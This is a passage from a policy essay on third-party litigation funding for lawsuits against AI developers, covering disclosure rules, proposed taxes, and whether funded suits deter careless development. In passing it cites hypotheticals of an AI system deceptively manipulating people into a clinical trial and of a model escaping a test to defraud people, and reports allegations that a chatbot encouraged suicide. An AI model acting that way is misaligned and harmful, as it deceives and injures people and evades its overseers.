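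Ohio's 2026 law has the attorney general review funding contracts but does not require all parties to reveal them in court (Fisher, 2026, *New Ohio law has AG reviewing litigation-funding contracts*). This protects clients without showing defendants the plaintiff's finances, but it depends on an attorney general with the time and interest to read the contracts. New Jersey's Assembly passed a disclosure bill by a wide margin after trial lawyers and funders had objected to a similar Senate bill (Law360, *NJ Assembly Passes Litigation Funding Disclosure Bill*). Because state rules differ, a firm that gathers chatbot clients from many states may have to satisfy several laws with one funding contract.

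### The proposed federal disclosure rule

Rule 26(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lists what each side must give the other at the start of a federal lawsuit. In March 2026, Lawyers for Civil Justice and the Chamber's legal reform institute proposed adding litigation funding to the list. A plaintiff would have to name any outside funder with a financial interest in the case and hand over the funding agreement.

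Supporters of disclosure rely mainly on an analogy with insurance. Courts used to disagree about whether plaintiffs could see a defendant's liability policy, until the rule-makers decided in 1970 that they could, so that both sides would know about the coverage when they negotiated. Courts now disagree in the same way about whether funding must be disclosed. The funders' association found more than 100 relevant orders, of which about 60 percent refused disclosure entirely and about 40 percent allowed some. *Court order limits disclosure of third-party litigation funder agreements* (Carroll, 2026) reports that federal courts in Northern California and New Jersey already require parties to identify certain funders, and that the Western District of Louisiana recently adopted its own disclosure rule.

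The analogy with insurance is weaker than it looks, because disclosing an insurance policy shows the plaintiff how much money is available to pay a judgment, while disclosing a funding agreement may show the defendant how long the plaintiff can afford to continue. An AI developer that knew a family's budget would run out before trial could wait. The funders' association argues that compulsory disclosure would most harm small businesses and vulnerable people, according to Mondaq's *ILFA Letter to Federal Rules Committee Highlights Benefits of Funding*. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *Litigation Funding Disclosure Proposals Rely on Flimsy Arguments* (2025), notes that rule-makers in Delaware and Texas considered the argument about funder control and declined to recommend automatic disclosure.

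The funders' association would rather have a judge read the contract privately to confirm that the plaintiff still controls the case. The proposal's sponsors object that the judge would be interpreting a complicated agreement without hearing from the other side, and that a plaintiff could ask for a protective order over sensitive terms. For AI suits, private review seems the better option, because it addresses the risk of the plaintiff losing control without revealing the plaintiff's budget to a far richer opponent.

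The proposal would affect the four sources of money differently. Ordinary bank loans are exempt, but the sponsors say that "inventory funding", money advanced against a firm's whole stock of cases, would count, so many of the specialist loans that mass-tort firms rely on could have to be disclosed. A gift would fall outside the rule if the donor had no financial interest in the result. It is less clear whether the rule would cover cash advances, because the explanatory note describes funding in terms of legal fees and the expenses of the action, and an injured person spends an advance on rent and food.

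The change would apply to federal cases, such as the suit over the Florida State University shooting, but not to the 33 suits against OpenAI coordinated in San Francisco, because federal rules do not bind state courts.

On 14 September 2026, a group of companies including Anthropic and Amazon sent the federal judiciary a letter asking for stricter disclosure requirements for litigation funding, according to Law360's *Big Biz Coalition Backs Litigation Funding Disclosure Rule*. The companies argued that without such requirements funders can operate "in the shadows". The U.S. Courts' official list attributes the letter to 214 companies. *Insurance Companies Join Letter to Push TPLF Disclosure in Federal Courts* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that the letter endorses the March proposal and that many large insurers signed it, including Allstate, AIG and State Farm.

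The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, a panel of judges, lawyers and professors, makes the initial decision and has had the idea on its agenda for more than a decade. In April 2026 the committee backed further work on it, according to Law360's *Judiciary Panel Backs Legal Finance Project, Subpoena Rules*. The minutes record concern that no single rule could cover every kind of funding in a fast-changing industry, which is similar to Garber's warning against broad rules. The committee met again on 21 October, but its minutes were not yet out five days later, according to *Senator Grassley Adds to Fight for Federal TPLF Disclosure* (Hemenway, 2026). New federal rules normally take effect more than two years after a draft is published, so on the usual timetable a draft published in August 2027 would come into force in December 2029.

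Congress could act sooner by passing Senator Chuck Grassley's Litigation Funding Transparency Act of 2026. The bill would require disclosure of funders and their agreements in federal class actions and multidistrict litigation (the federal procedure for grouping similar cases), according to the Institute for Legal Reform's *Sens. Grassley, Tillis, Kennedy, Cornyn Introduce Litigation Funding Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). It would not affect a family suing alone, but it would apply to large groups of AI claims in federal court, which are the claims funders are most likely to back.

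### Foreign money and taxes

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a House bill, H.R. 2675, would require parties to federal cases to disclose any foreign person, government or sovereign wealth fund with a contingent financial interest in the outcome. It would also ban foreign governments and sovereign wealth funds from funding suits. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill in November 2025, but the full House had still not voted on it a year later, according to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) statement urging its passage. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

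Supporters say a hostile state could use lawsuits to weaken American companies, and Grassley argues that foreign investors fund suits to learn trade secrets through discovery. The concern about trade secrets has some merit in AI cases, where plaintiffs ask for records of how companies design and test their models. But courts can already limit who sees these records, and a funder can decide whether to keep paying without seeing all of them. A ban would also exclude sovereign wealth funds, which can provide the long-term funding that slow AI cases need. Most AI suits could proceed without foreign money, so the bill would probably affect them less than a broad disclosure rule or a tax would.

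In 2025, Senator Thom Tillis proposed taxing funders' profits at up to 40.8 percent. Senate Republicans included a 31.8 percent version in that summer's budget bill, but dropped it after the Senate parliamentarian ruled that it did not qualify for the bill's fast-track procedure. The idea still has support. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called funders a "malignancy" at a House hearing on 15 September 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce then wrote to urge him to act, saying that funders exploit the tax code to pay little or no tax on their profits.

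If the Chamber is right about that, there is a fair case for taxing funders like other businesses. A special rate well above the ordinary corporate one is harder to justify, since defendant companies can deduct their own legal costs. It could also prevent many AI suits. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims paid after four years, the financiers needed to receive $195 million and could expect $200 million. If they had previously paid no tax and could deduct their losses, a 40.8 percent tax would raise the amount they needed to about $275 million, and a 31.8 percent tax to about $249 million.

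## Judging whether funded suits make AI developers more careful

If a tax or a disclosure rule drives investors away from AI suits, some injured people will never be able to sue. The public also loses, but only if those suits would have made developers more careful.

### How liability is supposed to work

Suppose a chatbot will cause $100 million of harm unless its developer takes a precaution. A developer that cares only about money will take the precaution if it costs less than what the developer would otherwise pay for the harm. If the developer would pay for 10 percent of the harm, it has a reason to spend up to $10 million on prevention. If litigation funding helps more people sue and that share rises to 30 percent, the limit rises to $30 million.

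In this example, funding would lead the developer to take a $20 million precaution it would otherwise skip. A $60 million precaution is also worth taking, since it prevents $100 million of harm, but the developer would skip it even with funding. When the harm is uncertain, the same reasoning applies to the harm multiplied by its probability.

Funding raises the share of harm that developers pay for only if it changes what happens to a claim. An investor who backs a strong case that a contingency-fee firm would have taken anyway may get a better settlement from the developer, or may just take part of the same settlement. And no investor can help people who never learn that an AI system contributed to their injury.

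The investor's cut does not itself weaken a developer's incentive to be careful, because that incentive depends on how much the developer pays, not on who receives the money. The policy analyst Dean Ball notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in injury suits, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. That is a good reason to doubt that lawsuits compensate people efficiently, but it has little bearing on deterrence.

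### Making up for harm that nobody pays for

When developers pay for only a small share of the harm they cause, the textbook remedy is to multiply damages by one over that share. If the share is 30 percent, courts would multiply each award by 3.3. The developer in the example would then expect to pay the full $100 million and would take the $60 million precaution.

Courts would need to know what share of the harm developers already pay for, though, and funding can change that share. Suppose courts multiply awards by ten because developers have been paying for 10 percent of the harm. If the bigger awards attract investors and the share rises to 30 percent before multiplying, a developer would expect to pay $300 million for $100 million of harm. It might then spend far too much on precautions or withdraw a useful product.

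In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil applies similar reasoning to disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and manipulates people into taking part, some of whom suffer severe side effects and sue. Weil calls this a near miss, because a more capable system with the same tendency to deceive might have done far more damage. He wants courts to add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked, on top of compensation for the actual injuries.

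In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil describes a system with a 0.01 percent chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001 percent chance of wiping out humanity. Counting only people alive today, that is an average of about 8,100 deaths. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure US regulators use, the developer would owe $81 billion, spread across the smaller cases that do reach court.

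The method depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, and plaintiffs could collect $10 billion for each, punitive damages could account for a $10 trillion disaster, or a million deaths at $10 million per life. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, they could account for 10,000 deaths.

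Current law is also an obstacle, because courts can award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far those damages can exceed compensatory damages. If legislators and judges removed these obstacles, investors would have a reason to look for near misses. A trial participant with mild side effects now has a claim that would cost more to bring than it could recover. Under Weil's proposal, the same claim could be worth a great deal if the system's behaviour had been dangerous enough. Juries would have to quantify the danger after hearing experts disagree about it. Weil thinks rough estimates would be good enough, provided they were not consistently too high or too low.

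### Damages that a developer cannot pay

A judgment-proof developer cannot lose more than it owns. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ketan Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has $5 billion in assets, a model that could cause $200 billion of harm, and a choice of three safety regimes. The table adds the option of doing nothing and assumes that a court would always hold the developer liable.

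| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to the public | Developer's expected loss | Developer's cost plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

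The comprehensive regime would be best for the public, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Funding can help a little by making liability more likely. With only a 10 percent chance of being held liable, the developer would do nothing, but at 30 percent it would buy the basic regime. More lawsuits beyond that point would not make it more careful, because even certain liability would not make the advanced regime worth buying.

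Ramakrishnan proposes holding developers liable only for negligence, since a developer that took reasonable care might then escape liability altogether. If the advanced regime were sure to satisfy a court, it would cost the developer $50 million in total, less than the $60 million for the basic one. But the comprehensive regime costs twice as much as the developer could ever expect to lose, so no liability rule would give the developer a financial reason to adopt it. Ramakrishnan warns that ruinous liability could even lead a developer to take bigger risks, because a developer already facing bankruptcy has little more to lose and might hope to earn its way out.

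In practice, managers may not make these calculations at all. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball argues that they tend to ignore such extreme costs rather than invest in preventing them.

Insurance would make more money available, and insurers could charge careless developers higher premiums. Weil expects them to rely on tests of AI models to decide what to cover and at what price. But a $10 billion policy would cover only a twentieth of the harm in Ramakrishnan's example, and Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophe could exceed what the insurance industry can underwrite. Insurers also dislike liability they can't predict. Ball recounts that in the 1980s the makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to afford insurance, and some could not get it at all. Funded suits that test new legal theories could make insurers similarly wary of AI developers.

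### Profitable suits and dangerous conduct

Investors choose claims by expected profit, which can be a poor measure of danger. If a criminal carries out a cyberattack using an AI model on the developer's own servers, the developer's records may show it, but victims may never prove which model was used if it was one that anyone can download. Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a reason to prefer releasing models for download, which is riskier. Investors would presumably fund the claims that plaintiffs can prove, which would strengthen that incentive.

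Some harms have no plaintiff. Weil accepts that nobody could bring an injury suit over election interference by AI systems. Nobody could sue a developer, either, for publishing information that helped its rivals catch up and so pushed the industry into hasty releases.

A suit over one harm can still reduce others if the same carelessness causes them all. The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week. The benefit of suits like theirs will extend well beyond preventing suicide if they lead the company to test all its models for longer, but not if it only adds a better filter for conversations about suicide.

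Investors also prefer defendants with money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese startup and built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. Someone injured by it would find Anthropic the easiest company to sue, whichever was most to blame. Anthropic might well win, but it would still have to pay its lawyers.

### Suits against developers that did nothing wrong

A precaution is worth buying only if it reduces what the developer pays in lawsuits. Suppose a careless developer would pay $30 million, while a careful one would still pay $20 million because people blame its chatbot for deaths it did not cause. Being careful then saves only $10 million. If litigation funding raises both amounts equally, the saving stays the same and the developer has no more reason to be careful.

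This could happen with chatbot suits, where it is often hard to tell what caused a death. Ball adds that juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries, which makes it harder for a developer to know how much care is worth taking. Non-recourse funders provide some protection because they have good reason to reject weak claims, though lenders to law firms can be less selective. A funder may still back a weak claim if the defendant is likely to settle.

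### Confidential settlements

A confidential settlement costs the developer that signs it as much as a public one would, but other developers learn less from it because they don't find out the amount and no court rules on what counted as reasonable care.

A settlement may also spare the developer damage to its reputation. Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Brian Fitzpatrick, who wrote that several studies had found that the risk to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it might lose. The works cited for this date from 1983 and 1993, and the second is about fraud, so they are fairly weak evidence about AI companies. However, a complaint is usually public from the day the plaintiff files it, and OpenAI has already had to answer the Raine family's allegations in public. A settlement therefore mainly prevents anyone from finding out whether such allegations are true.

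### A reason not to look for risks

Ramakrishnan's most serious objection is that liability discourages developers from investigating their own products. If a developer tests its model and finds a danger, it creates evidence that it knew the model could cause harm, which could expose it to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentive not to investigate. Ramakrishnan thinks this incentive matters more with AI because so much of the expertise is inside the companies, and the public relies on them to discover what could go wrong.

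Funding probably makes this worse, because a well-financed plaintiff can afford to search for damaging documents and hire an expert to explain them. But a developer with no evidence of testing would struggle to argue that it took reasonable care. In its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, for example, OpenAI pleaded that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for users' mental health.

Making developers liable without proof of negligence would not solve the problem, because evidence that they knew of a danger would still lead to larger awards. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could instead impose extra damages on developers that failed to investigate and disclose the harm they caused, or to employ independent auditors. Litigation funders would then profit from finding developers that had not investigated. He doubts this would be enough, and concludes that the law must require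 developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

### Ball's case against relying on lawsuits

Ball accepts that developers should pay when their own systems misbehave, for example if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, but he objects to making them pay for what their customers do. He argues that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and nobody can sue the phone company because a swindler used a telephone. Since intelligence is involved in everything people do, he reasons, almost any misuse of AI is in some sense foreseeable. Ball also worries that juries with no technical expertise would set the first real safety standards, in whatever order the cases arrived, and that one bad ruling could set American companies back in their competition with China.

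This objection is strong against the suit over the Florida State University shooting, which blames OpenAI for a user's crime, but much weaker against suits in which families allege that ChatGPT itself encouraged a suicide.

Ball proposes that private bodies licensed by the government certify developers that meet their safety standards. Certified developers would be immune from suits over misuse unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Investors would then have little reason to fund misuse claims against them, and the certifiers' standards would have to replace the threat of liability in keeping those developers careful.

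In Hyperdimensional, Ball also suggests that developers and business customers could divide the risk by contract. A reader replied that a bystander has no contract with the developer, and that high legal costs hurt the injured person more than the company. The reader proposed making litigation cheaper rather than abolishing the claim. Funding lets an injured person put off paying for litigation, but doesn't make it cheaper.

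In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued in Lawfare that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, has an important but secondary role in governing advanced AI, and that they would prefer regulation if they had to choose. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. He told AXRP that liability also spares the government from needing to know which precautions work. The case for regulation seems stronger for catastrophic risk, because the developer in Ramakrishnan's example would not buy the best safety regime under any liability rule. Weil's argument is more convincing for injuries that a developer can afford to pay for.

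### What developers have done so far

There are few outcomes to judge from so far. The Florida mother's suit against Character.AI was heading for a settlement in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless. The suits against OpenAI are at an earlier stage. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December that the families did not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is far larger than any award a single family could expect, but it concerned copyright, so it is weak evidence of how developers respond to injury claims.

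Some products changed after people sued. Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025, about a year after the Florida suit began. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August 2026, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That was a year after the Raine family sued OpenAI and two months after Florida became the first state to do so.

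The timing fits the deterrence argument but does not prove it. Both companies also faced bad publicity and pressure from politicians, and Meta settled with the states in the same month OpenAI launched the teenage version. Internal documents could show what the companies were reacting to, if a court makes them public.

Other industries provide better evidence that lawsuits can improve safety. Ramakrishnan cites a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that private litigators had helped start car recalls by investigating defects themselves. But the study concerns lawsuits in general, not the effect of outside money. To measure that effect, a researcher would need to compare companies facing funded suits with similar companies facing unfunded ones. This would be difficult with AI, because there are only a few large developers and most funding contracts are secret. An industry with many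 defendants, such as medical devices, would be a better place to try.

### Other ways to put pressure on developers

A contingency-fee firm with enough capital can sue without an investor. It chooses cases much as a funder would, so it will also pass over dangerous conduct that has not yet produced a valuable claim. But the client doesn't also have to give a funder part of the settlement. The more money such firms have, the less difference outside funding makes to developers.

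Nonprofits can choose cases for their importance, so they can take on novel claims that an investor would consider too risky. One such group, Tech Justice Law, had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California with its co-counsel before October's suits, according to Bernard and Hendrix. Nonprofits often share the work with commercial firms, though, which still need to be paid.

State attorneys general can sue over conduct that no investor would fund a lawsuit about. The eight who sued OpenAI on 14 October accuse it mainly of making unfounded claims about safety, so their cases may depend less on proving what caused any one person's injury. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages, and some want limits on self-improving models until OpenAI can show that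 the models share human values. Iowa is also suing over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. An order to test agents more carefully might benefit the public a great deal, but an investor would earn nothing from it.

Public enforcement depends on politics. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. Enforcement may also depend on private money. The eight states share counsel, and it is not clear who is paying them. States sometimes hire private firms for a percentage of any money recovered, and a firm hired on those terms might borrow to finance the work, as it would for an injured family.

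Attorneys general also answer to the people of their own states. The Habibs, one of the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco, live in Lebanon, where their 15-year-old son died. They have no American attorney general to act for them, so they need a lawyer who can afford to take the case.
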